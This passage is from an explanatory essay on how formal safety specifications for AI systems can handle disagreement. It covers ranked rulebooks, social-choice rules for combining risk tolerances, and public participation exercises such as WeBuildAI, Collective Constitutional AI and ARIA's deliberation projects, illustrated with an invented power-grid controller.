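The fairness dispute supports a more favourable view of formal methods. A rule in ordinary language, such as "treat both groups fairly", would have let a developer choose one definition without telling anyone. Precise definitions showed that meeting either side's demand meant giving up some of what the other wanted, and critics can attack a definition or number they can see. Formal languages can also express more than weighted scores can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logic for preferences that extend over time. For example, a resident might want no district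 to lose power two evenings running, which a score based only on the present moment can't capture.

The two views can be reconciled, because Dobbe and colleagues say that formal methods aren't enough by themselves, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that their theorem chooses a definition. But a formula can show a trade-off only between things that somebody has already put into it. For the meter plan, a resident would first have to object in ordinary words that monitoring is a harm. An engineer could then calculate how many patients would lose power without monitoring, and the residents could argue about that number.

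### Ranked rules

People who can't agree on weights may still agree on which rules matter more. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe the rulebooks, or ranked sets of rules, that they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule includes a measure of how badly a possible outcome violates it. When the rules are in a complete order, the car picks the outcome that least violates the top rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. For instance, it will cross a double line to avoid a collision, and nobody has to calculate how many metres over the line would be as bad as a collision.

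A strict ranking can be more drastic than its authors intend. If preventing power losses ranked above privacy, the grid controller would monitor all 500,000 homes even if that reduced the chance of one power loss by only one in a billion.

A car passing a stopped vehicle can stay in its lane and pass close by, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the rulebook leaves lane keeping and clearance unranked, neither path is better, and making one slightly shorter doesn't change that. So a rulebook can represent options that are on a par, which a weighted score can't. But the car has to take one path, so developers add rankings until the order is complete.

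Censi and colleagues tested how the ranking affects a car's choice between two collisions. They made the planning software detect two oncoming vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. One was in the opposite lane, and the other was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. When all collisions counted equally, the software swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When the researchers gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it stayed in its lane, where the crash would be faster. That choice reduces the company's liability and spares people in the opposite lane who did nothing wrong, but someone who counts only physical injury would reject it.

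Censi and colleagues rank human safety first and consider the other priorities open to discussion. They say the important rules on safety and liability should come from national and global regulations after an informed public debate, not from engineers. Until such regulations exist, the developer ranks the rules.

### Short lists and local versions

People who can't agree on how to rank harms might still agree that a few outcomes must never happen. A specification could ban those and leave the rest to whoever runs the system. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024) points to the EU AI Act, which bans AI in certain situations, including some uses of facial recognition. But he also shows how much views of which harms matter can differ. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety problems, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047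 concentrated on mass casualties and large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either text and fail the other.

A shorter list of harms is easier to agree on, but it protects fewer people. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner aren't "existential" for the woman in them. A list of threats to all humanity would leave that harm out. Even two bans can conflict. Some residents might want to forbid minute-by-minute meter monitoring, and others might want to forbid cutting off power to any ventilator. If that monitoring is the only way to find unregistered ventilators, the controller can guarantee that it obeys both bans only by never disconnecting homes.

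Another response is to let communities have their own versions. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook with regional additions, such as a rule about which side of the road to drive on. A region can rank rules that the base left unranked, but it must put any new rule at the bottom so that the existing priorities still hold. A town that sees monitoring as a grave harm therefore couldn't rank a new privacy rule above those in the base, which leaves most of the power with whoever writes the base.

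People within a community also disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of research on making language models reflect people's varied views, gives a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts that half of the whole population prefers A. A specification that matches a town's average opinion could misrepresent its residents in the same way. None of the 29 works that fit the review's classification tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or demographic group.

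Local rules work best when their effects stay local, as with rules about which side of the road to drive on. On a power grid, a district that refuses monitoring may keep its privacy with little effect on others. But if it exempts itself from power cuts, other districts have to take more of them.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. People don't need to share a judge's values to agree on how a judge should behave. Similarly, a patient might prefer the controller to cut her neighbours' power first, but still agree that a grid operator should treat districts evenly. Adding up preferences would count her wish for special treatment, whereas in a negotiation about the role she would consider what rule she could accept for everybody.

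This seems the most promising response for a system with a narrow job. A general-purpose assistant may have to act as a tutor, a travel agent and a programmer in one afternoon, so its role gives less guidance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant, though they present their proposal as a research agenda, not a tested method. People may also disagree about what that ideal requires. The parties could use a voting rule that favors widely acceptable options, or a public consultation, but somebody has to decide whom to invite and what happens if the participants don't agree.

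The table applies each response to the meter plan.

| Response | A possible rule for the meter plan | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules | Preventing power losses comes before privacy | Whoever ranks the rules, and the developer where two have no ranking |
| A short list of bans | The company may never sell or publish household data | Whoever writes the list, and the company on everything else |
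| Local versions | Each district chooses whether to allow monitoring | Whoever draws the boundaries and writes the common rules |
| Norms for a role | A grid operator may look for medical equipment but nothing else | Whoever selects the parties and declares that they have agreed |

A company could adopt any of these and keep the important decisions for itself. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries warn of "pluralism washing" in priorities for AI safety research that they set out in connection with a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They consider voting and similar procedures legitimate ways to handle disagreement, but say that technical methods for representing many viewpoints don't address deeper problems of bias and power, and can distract from them.

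The grid company might decide on its own to monitor every home, then let each district choose the order of its power cuts and advertise this as public control. Residents could test that claim by asking whether an objection had ever stopped or changed a plan the company wanted to keep.

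## Can different risk tolerances be combined into one limit?

Suppose the invented grid company asks ten residents to name the highest yearly risk they would accept from the controller, instead of deciding alone. Nine say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 10. Averaging their answers gives a limit of about 1 in 100, which comes almost entirely from the one resident's answer and is 10,000 times looser than the other nine asked for.

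Suppose nine people would accept a risk of 1 in a million and a tenth would accept 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of their answers is about 1 in 100, which is almost entirely due to the tenth person. The geometric mean (multiply the ten answers and take the tenth root) is about 1 in 316,000, but a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median, 1 in a million, avoids both problems, but it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority objects, since it would stay the same if four of the nine wanted no risk at all.

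An answer like this also mixes values with beliefs. Suppose two residents both ask for a limit of 1 in 100,000. One finds any higher risk unacceptable. The other would accept 1 in 10,000 but suspects that the company's estimates are ten times too low, so he asks for a stricter limit. A trustworthy audit could change the second resident's answer but not the first's. It therefore seems sensible to ask people about their beliefs and values separately, then combine each separately. Economists have proved that this approach has a drawback too.

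### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Suppose the controller needs a rule for the next severe shortage. Rule A protects homes if the shortage comes in winter and factories if it comes in summer. Rule B does the reverse. A patient cares only about homes and expects a winter shortage, while a factory owner cares only about factories and thinks a summer shortage is a little more likely. A rule's score is the value of what it protects in each season times the probability of a shortage in that season, summed over both seasons.

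| | Chance of winter | Value of protecting homes | Value of protecting factories | Score of Rule A | Score of Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 90% | 6 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Factory owner | 40% | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of the two | 65% | 3 | 5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Both people prefer Rule A. But a group that uses their average probability and their average values prefers Rule B, which neither of them wants. The reason is visible in the difference between the two scores:

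`A − B = (P(winter) − P(summer)) × (value of homes − value of factories)`

Both brackets are positive for the patient and negative for the factory owner, so the product is positive for both people. With the averages, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so the product is negative. To respect what the two people agree on, the group has to side with the same person on both the season and what matters more.

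Different weights would fix this example, but other examples would then fail. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered every procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. Only dictatorial procedures meet both requirements, meaning that the group always takes its beliefs from one particular member.

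Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result by requiring the group to choose like a single rational person. If the group must follow every unanimous strict preference, then under some technical conditions one member's preferences determine the group's. If the group must also be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and adopt any preference that at least one member holds and nobody opposes, no procedure can meet all the requirements.

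These results apply when experts estimate the probability of harm and a panel of residents chooses ε, because this arrangement also separates beliefs from values. It could reject a plan that every resident wants, and whether that is a fault depends on why they want it.

Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that agreement has no moral force when it rests on opposing values and opposing predictions. His example is a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some people want it because they expect foreign goods and habits to end the old way of life. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. They can't both be right, and whichever group is wrong will regret the bridge. Mongin concludes that a foreign funder shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

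Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe another case, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, each expects a gain of 0.1 (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5). If they shared the same beliefs about who would win, at least one would not want to fight.

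Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement so that the group has to respect unanimity only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group's probabilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. This lets the group combine probabilities and values separately without a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues welcome this result because a government could use the impossibility results as an excuse for ignoring minorities.

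The group must still choose which average to use. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to revise its beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives, and finds that it must then combine values by ordinary weighted sums but beliefs geometrically. Suppose one expert puts a yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, and the geometric average is about 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the controller fails on the ordinary average but passes on the geometric one.

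*Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), on the same problem, separates the two tasks more sharply. It treats what a group should believe as a question about knowledge and how the group should weigh its members' interests as a question of ethics, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to answer both. That seems right, and it supports keeping the experts' estimates separate from the residents' choice of limit. The drawback is that the residents may sometimes not get what they all say they want, but only when their beliefs conflict.

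### Three reasons to refuse an option

A group could also ask which limits it is willing to allow, instead of looking for one combined number. In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme at ARIA called for voting or bargaining methods that could handle irreconcilable differences in people's risk tolerances. One of the projects ARIA funded, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, is on aggregating safety preferences.

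*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which that project supported, studies how to get from individual consent to collective consent. In one example, the operator of an autonomous energy grid must decide which actions the system may take without human approval. Each voter scores every option and says which ones she finds acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which may contain all of them or none, and somebody else then chooses from the list.

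Dong and colleagues give three reasons for refusing an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. They also want anyone to be able to trace every refusal to the voters or the better option that caused it.

Support is the easiest to check. An approval-threshold rule permits every option that at least a fixed share of voters accept, such as half or 90%. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only rules that treat all voters alike, treat options alike if everyone scores them the same, never drop an option because one more person accepts it, and judge each option independently of the others. But a threshold rule counts only how many voters accept an option, so it can't distinguish 30% of voters with scattered, mild objections from 30% who all put the option near the bottom.

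The Disapproval Veto Core is a rule for protecting minorities. It adapts a rule that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, which could block options that nearly everyone accepts and permit one that nobody accepts. In the new version, a group of s people out of n can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the share of all options that every member strictly prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n. So 30% of voters can block roughly the worst 30% of the options if they agree on which those are and find them all unacceptable. Moulin showed that any rule guaranteeing minorities more blocking power than this would sometimes leave no option permitted.

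This rule can permit an option that has little support. Dong and colleagues considered doubling everyone's blocking power, which would ensure majority support but also double the power of every small group. Their preferred solution, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, replaces s/n with s/a, where a is the number of people who accept the option. If objectors outnumber supporters, s/a is above 1 and the objectors can block the option wherever it ranks. Small groups gain little, since a tenth of the voters can block about 11% of the options instead of 10%. Three-tenths can block about 43% instead of 30%.

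Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs to find those that are clearly better. A voter counts in favour of option A over option B if she accepts A and rejects B, or if she rejects both but dislikes A less. The disapproval Smith set contains the options that can reach every other option through a chain of pairwise wins or ties. If there are options that every voter accepts, the set consists of exactly those.

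### Ten people and ten limits

Suppose ten residents vote on ten risk limits, numbered from the strictest (1) to the loosest (10). Seven residents accept every limit. The other three accept only limits 1 to 5 and always prefer a stricter limit to a looser one.

Under the Disapproval Veto Core, three people in ten can block a limit only if they all prefer more than 70% of the list to it. They prefer eight limits to limit 9 and nine to limit 10, so they can block those two. They prefer exactly seven limits to limit 8, which isn't more than 70%, so limit 8 passes. (With 100 limits instead of ten, they could block 29, which is closer to the 30% the rule promises.)

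Seven people accept each of the looser limits, so under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core the three have a blocking power of 3/7, or about 43%. To block a limit, they must prefer more than 57% of the list to it, as they do for limits 7 to 10.

| Rule | Limits that pass |
|---|---|
| Majority approval | 1 to 10 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 1 to 8 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 1 to 6 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 1 to 5 |
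| Unanimous approval | 1 to 5 |

A company that wants to save money will presumably choose the loosest limit that passes, so the choice of rule determines whether the grid runs under limit 10, 8, 6 or 5. Under the first three rules, the patients could face a risk they said was unacceptable.

Unanimity looks attractive in this example because everybody accepts five of the limits. It can fail if some people object to strict limits, perhaps because a controller under a very strict one could hardly prevent any blackouts. Suppose three residents accept only limits 1 to 5, three accept only limits 6 to 10 and prefer looser ones, and four accept everything. No limit is then acceptable to all. Seven people accept each limit, so majority approval passes all ten and doesn't narrow the choice. The Disapproval Veto Core removes two limits at each end, leaving 3 to 8, and the Approval-Weighted version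 leaves only 5 and 6. The veto rules are most useful in such conflicts because they move the result toward the middle without needing a limit that everyone accepts.

Sometimes a mixture of options can satisfy everyone. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives the example of sending 90% of an AI system's traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one, so that the overall risk meets every party's threshold. On the grid, a bold controller might carry a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year and prevent 100 outages, while a cautious one carries no risk and prevents no outages. Patients accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and businesses want at least 40 outages prevented. Running the bold controller on 45% of days gives a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 and prevents 45 outages. A mixture helps here because the two groups care about different things. If they disagree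 only about how strict one limit should be, mixing two limits only gives another limit between them.

### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues tried their rules on five datasets. In OpenAI's CoVal, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. The second dataset contained nine polls of voters in real elections, and the third contained 600 computer-generated elections. The last two were built from moral judgements. In one, 301 people said how much various features should matter in choosing who gets a kidney. In the other, the researchers treated 137 countries as voters, with values estimated from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.

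The table shows how often two of the rules permitted something they arguably should not have.

| Dataset | Votes held | Majority approval passed an option that a minority could block under the Disapproval Veto Core | Disapproval Veto Core passed an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
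| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the computer-generated elections, majority approval failed the minority test 115 times out of 600. The Disapproval Veto Core's failures were often severe. In the typical political election, it permitted an option that only 4% of voters accepted.

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never failed either test, as the proofs guarantee, but it permitted about as many options as majority approval on every dataset. Like the other two rules, it did badly at excluding options when a clearly better one existed. In 175 of the CoVal votes, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone, yet each rule, in at least 132 of those votes, also permitted answers that somebody had rejected. Applying the Smith set to the options that survive the Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixed this but left very few options. For kidneys, it often left about one candidate in 100.

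These results show that each rule's weaknesses appear in ordinary data, not only in contrived examples. They are weaker evidence of how people would vote on risk, because none of the datasets contains a vote on a risk limit. In the kidney and Moral Machine data, nobody was asked which options were acceptable. The researchers generated the options at random and calculated which were acceptable from people's or countries' estimated values. Many participants in the political polls ranked only their favourites, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a poor basis for measuring what a minority most dislikes.

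### Who votes, and on which list?

In a real region, ten residents would be a sample of perhaps a million voters, of whom 20,000, or 2%, depend on medical equipment. With ten limits on the list, a group needs more than 10% of the votes to block even the loosest one under the Disapproval Veto Core, so these patients could not block any of them. A rule that protects minorities in proportion to their numbers does little for a small minority that faces most of the danger.

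The patients could have more votes each. To match the power of the three residents in ten, each patient would need 21 votes. In the ten-person example, the three objectors could block limits 7 to 10 with two votes each, and every limit they reject with three. There is a good argument for extra votes, since a mistake that leaves a neighbour with a warm fridge might kill a patient. But somebody has to decide how many, and a shop worker who would lose wages in a blackout also has a claim to extra votes.

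Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder, including the public at large. They expect different groups to deserve different weights at different stages of development, and suggest that a council of citizens with expert advisers could set them. They want this decision to be democratic so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public. The council raises a similar problem, because somebody must choose it and give its members votes. A legislature could settle this by choosing the council, much as it decides who may vote in elections, but no theorem determines the right choice.

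Bachmann and colleagues also ask the stakeholders the earlier question of whether to use AI for the task at all. The ten-limit vote doesn't include that question, so somebody who wants human operators to keep running the grid can only vote for the strictest limit on the list.

Whoever controls the list of options can change which limits pass, because under the veto rules a group's power to block a limit depends on the share of options it prefers to that limit. Suppose the company adds ten extremely loose limits that everybody rejects. All ten fail, but the three objectors now prefer only nine of the 20 limits (45%) to limit 10. They can no longer block it, and limits 1 to 10 all pass under both veto rules. If a patients' group instead adds ten very strict limits that everyone accepts, the three can block all five of the limits they reject. Adding options in this way can't change which of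 the original limits pass under majority approval, and in this example it doesn't change the Smith set either.

Putting every possible limit on the list doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the list covers all limits between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the objectors can block the top 30% of that range. They can then block limits looser than about 1 in 1,400 if the scale is linear, or looser than about 1 in 8,000 if it is logarithmic. Engineers generally draw risk on logarithmic scales, so they could give the objectors much more power without intending to.

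Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully and leave incentives to lie to future research. In the ten-person example, the three objectors gain nothing under the Disapproval Veto Core by pretending to reject more limits or by changing their rankings, because they can't block more than two limits however they vote. The Smith set is much easier to manipulate. If a single resident claims to accept only limit 1, it becomes the only unanimously accepted limit, and limits 2 to 5 disappear from the result. Unanimous approval has the same weakness, because a rule that strongly protects an honest objector can also let a dishonest one control the result.

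Future people can't vote. For a controller with a 20-year life, this mostly affects children and people who haven't yet moved to the region or fallen ill. For a risk of human extinction, it affects everyone who might live later. Present voters seem to give future people some weight, since a majority in the Queensland survey would support a 50-year delay to advanced AI. A designer could also add seats for trustees who vote on behalf of later generations. If the number of seats were proportional to the number of people who may one day live, the trustees would outvote everyone alive, but if there were only a few seats, they could block almost nothing. It is also unclear how the trustees should vote, because future people would bear the risks of AI but might also inherit its benefits.

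### Should uninformed votes bind anyone?

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers who train language models on human feedback already use a voting rule. They typically ask many people which of two answers is better, then fit a model that gives each answer a single score. Under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule, an 18th-century election method, would. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

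This rule tends to favour answers that nobody minds much over those that divide people, which may suit a chatbot. Adding a near-duplicate of one answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of people prefer a cautious answer to a bold one, so the cautious answer wins when there are only two. If we then add a clumsy paraphrase of the bold answer, which everyone likes slightly less than the original, 40% of people prefer the bold answer to the cautious one and 100% prefer it to the paraphrase, for an average of 70%. The cautious answer averages 60%, so the bold answer now wins.

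*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which came out of a workshop in Berkeley, argues for bringing voting theory into AI development. Its best argument is that when people disagree and a developer needs one model or one limit, some rule will combine their views, and it is better to choose that rule knowingly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and also suggests drawing on voting theory to manage it.

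The opposing view is that a rule can be fair to every voter and still produce a bad limit, because people formed their preferences without knowing enough. Mongin argues more generally that even if everyone prefers to build a bridge, that isn't by itself a reason to build it, since they may not have considered how it will redirect trade. He thinks an observer must also know people's reasons. By this standard, a list of ten accepted or rejected limits contains too little information to justify binding anyone.

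The objection is strongest against votes that rest on factual mistakes, some of which the experts' estimates can correct before the vote. It is weaker against a patient who has seen the estimates and still refuses the risk. Whoever decides which voters are "informed" might also leave out the ones who disagree. So the objection is a good reason to inform voters, but not to let a company decide for them. Bachmann and colleagues, who favour collective control, expect it to require deliberation because most of the people affected aren't experts in machine learning.

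Mongin also shows that expert information may not be enough if voters don't hear from each other. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own and put it back. Someone then asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will reason that the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even. An observer should therefore conclude the opposite of what they agreed on, even though each answered sensibly. If they hear each other's answers, both will change their minds.

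Something similar could happen in a vote on the grid. One patient knows that the backup batteries fail early in the cold, but accepts the limit because they expect the emergency line to send help. Another knows that nobody answers the emergency line on winter nights, but trusts the batteries. Both would vote for the limit, but if they talked to each other first, both would probably reject it.

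## Can affected people take part in writing and revising specifications?

Residents can correct each other's mistakes about batteries and emergency lines by talking, but this changes the grid controller only if somebody lets them write part of its rules. A few organisations have tried to involve the public in writing rules for AI systems. Mostly the public helped write guidance in ordinary language, and the organisation decided what to do with it. The clearest case of affected people producing a rule that a computer can run comes from a food charity.

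### A food charity's allocation rule

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. A dispatcher chooses a recipient for each donation. Choosing the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but one in a poorer area may need the food more. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let a small group of donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff decide how an algorithm should weigh factors such as distance and need.

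Participants discussed which facts should count, such as travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food. Each participant then compared pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the donation, and software fitted a scoring formula to those choices. Participants could also write their own formula by giving points to each fact. They then picked the formula that represented them better, and most picked the fitted one. When a donation comes in, each participant's formula ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a list for the dispatcher.

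Participants also decided how much each group's formulas should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff nearly half the vote (46%), recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The families who eat the food had no group of their own, and the recipient organisations presumably spoke for them.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations. It would have sent more food to poorer areas than the human dispatchers had, with about the same travel distances. The staff also learned from the project that their own decisions had been inconsistent.

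This is evidence that people can write a formal rule by judging examples, without reading a formula. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the rule contains no risk threshold, nobody had to prove anything about it, and a badly chosen delivery does much less damage than a power cut to a ventilator.

People can also judge the same example differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people ten times in two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. A designer who asks each person only once may therefore base the rule on answers that some of them would soon change.

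Combining the formulas can also underrepresent a minority. According to a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined a method that simply averages people's weights. Under this method, a minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and its share falls further as the majority and minority disagree more.

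To see why, suppose each group weighs two considerations, so its weights can be drawn as an arrow on a graph. Suppose also that the arrows are equally long and the disputed cases are spread evenly. If the weights are averaged, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart. At 150 degrees, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's instead of turning the averaged arrow, so it stays close to the majority's. *WeBuildAI* used voting rather than averaging, so these figures don't apply to the charity's rule, but a grid company could easily choose averaging because it is simpler.

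### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, ran the best-known exercise with a language model in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements on how an AI model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's.

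The researchers removed duplicate and unsuitable statements, kept the ones with broad support across the opinion groups, and reworded them as a constitution, a list of ordinary-language principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as the other and showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

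OpenAI did something similar for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *Collective Alignment* (2025), it reported asking more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts and explain their rankings. Dong and colleagues later tested their voting rules on the resulting data, called CoVal. OpenAI found that people mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they didn't. It did not adopt other proposals, including ones to allow erotica for adults and political content tailored on request.

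This arrangement resembles one that Sherry Arnstein described in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as a form of tokenism, because people who are only consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. *WeBuildAI* is higher up the ladder because the participants' formulas produced the list, although the charity could have stopped using it.

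*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) argues that companies can use participation as cheap labour or good publicity. People who rank hundreds of answers improve a product that somebody else owns. The paper calls on developers to recognise this as work and to build longer relationships with the communities affected.

Arnstein's objection describes both company exercises well, but they still had some value. OpenAI learned where people disagreed with its text, and it gave reasons for some of its refusals. A company could go further by promising, before it sees the results, either to adopt any proposal with enough support or to publish its reasons for refusing. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework of "democracy levels" for describing how democratically a decision is made, and calls the Anthropic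 exercise and Meta's Community Forums "initial steps".

Many more such discussions have taken place. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) lists online forums on AI regulation in Taiwan, on AI agents in five countries, and on AI agents and frontier AI in India and the United States in November 2025. Companies can learn from such forums what informed people think, but the forums don't oblige anyone to change a model.

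Developers have mostly asked the public how AI should behave, rather than how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. OpenAI asked 1,000 people how ChatGPT should answer awkward questions, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and scored its Preparedness Framework 0% on that criterion.

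According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of the public to vote on which AI risks developers should test for. This affects which harms researchers look at, but not how much of each harm is allowed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* claims that its public evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. To check this claim, which comes from the organisation that ran the evaluations, outsiders would need to know which decisions changed.

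Researchers tend to invite professionals to discuss risk thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals for public input, for example through panels with several kinds of stakeholders. A patient hasn't asked a civil-society expert to accept a risk for her, even if the expert knows far more about AI than she does.

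### Seats without votes

A 2012 EU regulation requires European standards organisations to encourage and help consumer, environmental and social groups to take part in their work. The EU pays part of the cost for a few European associations, including ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation. Both have followed the work on AI standards. They can attend meetings, see drafts and propose wording, but only the national standards bodies vote on the final text.

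Affected people can influence a specification by joining the committee that writes it. Someone who sees an early draft can ask why its definition of harm leaves out psychological injury, before 30 other clauses depend on that definition. Committees also prefer agreement to votes, so a persistent member can win changes even without a vote. But that member needs to know the technical vocabulary, and a company can afford to send several people. National standards bodies also publish drafts for comment, although few people would know when to look.

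Standards bodies have their own reason to want wider participation. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) quotes ISO Guide 51, the international guide to covering safety in standards, which defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Engineers have no special method for discovering those values, so if hardly anyone outside industry takes part, the committee has to guess what society accepts or leave the question to whoever uses the standard.

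### ARIA's call for deliberation

ARIA is one of the few funders to have paid for work on public deliberation about formal specifications. In an October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It asked which tools and processes would best help a representative group deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. It also asked how to find out what F-N curves (limits on how often accidents of each size may happen) a society would accept for AI.

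The call allowed four kinds of result: mathematical theories, algorithms, decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws, and philosophical or strategic insights. This breadth made sense for a new subject, but a team could succeed without any affected person helping to write a specification.

ARIA chose six teams, which work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI companies, verifying a system without revealing private information, combining safety preferences, and "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure". Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads the last team. The foundation describes its task as designing and coordinating deliberative processes "for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems", which is almost exactly what the grid's residents would need.

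No formal specification from that project appears to be public yet. If the six projects began in spring 2025 and used the full 18 months, they would have finished in about autumn 2026, so reports may still be coming. The team has published voting rules for combining safety preferences (Dong and colleagues). These rules help once people have voted, but they don't cover how people should learn about the grid, define the harms or check the formula.

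While these teams were working, ARIA turned towards cybersecurity. That makes deliberation harder to test, because a verified firewall doesn't require anyone in particular to give something up. On a power grid, by contrast, the public can see who loses power when others keep it.

Ammann writes that this work will have succeeded if the specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Including "on reflection" is sensible, because people's first reactions may rest on mistakes. But it's easy to claim that people would endorse a rule on reflection, and hard for them to prove otherwise. A stricter test would be whether a group of affected people, given time and information, actually endorsed it. ARIA could use such a test in its second funding call, worth £1 million and planned for about the end of 2026, which is meant to evaluate the effects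 on society.

| Attempt | What it produced | Who kept the final word |
|---|---|---|
| *WeBuildAI* | a formal rule for ranking recipients | the charity and its dispatcher |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | principles in ordinary language and a trial model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | changes to ordinary-language guidance | OpenAI |
| Civil-society seats in European standards work | comments on technical prose | national standards bodies |
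| ARIA's projects on deliberation and voting | voting rules, but no published formal specification so far | not yet settled |

### Dividing the work between the public and the experts

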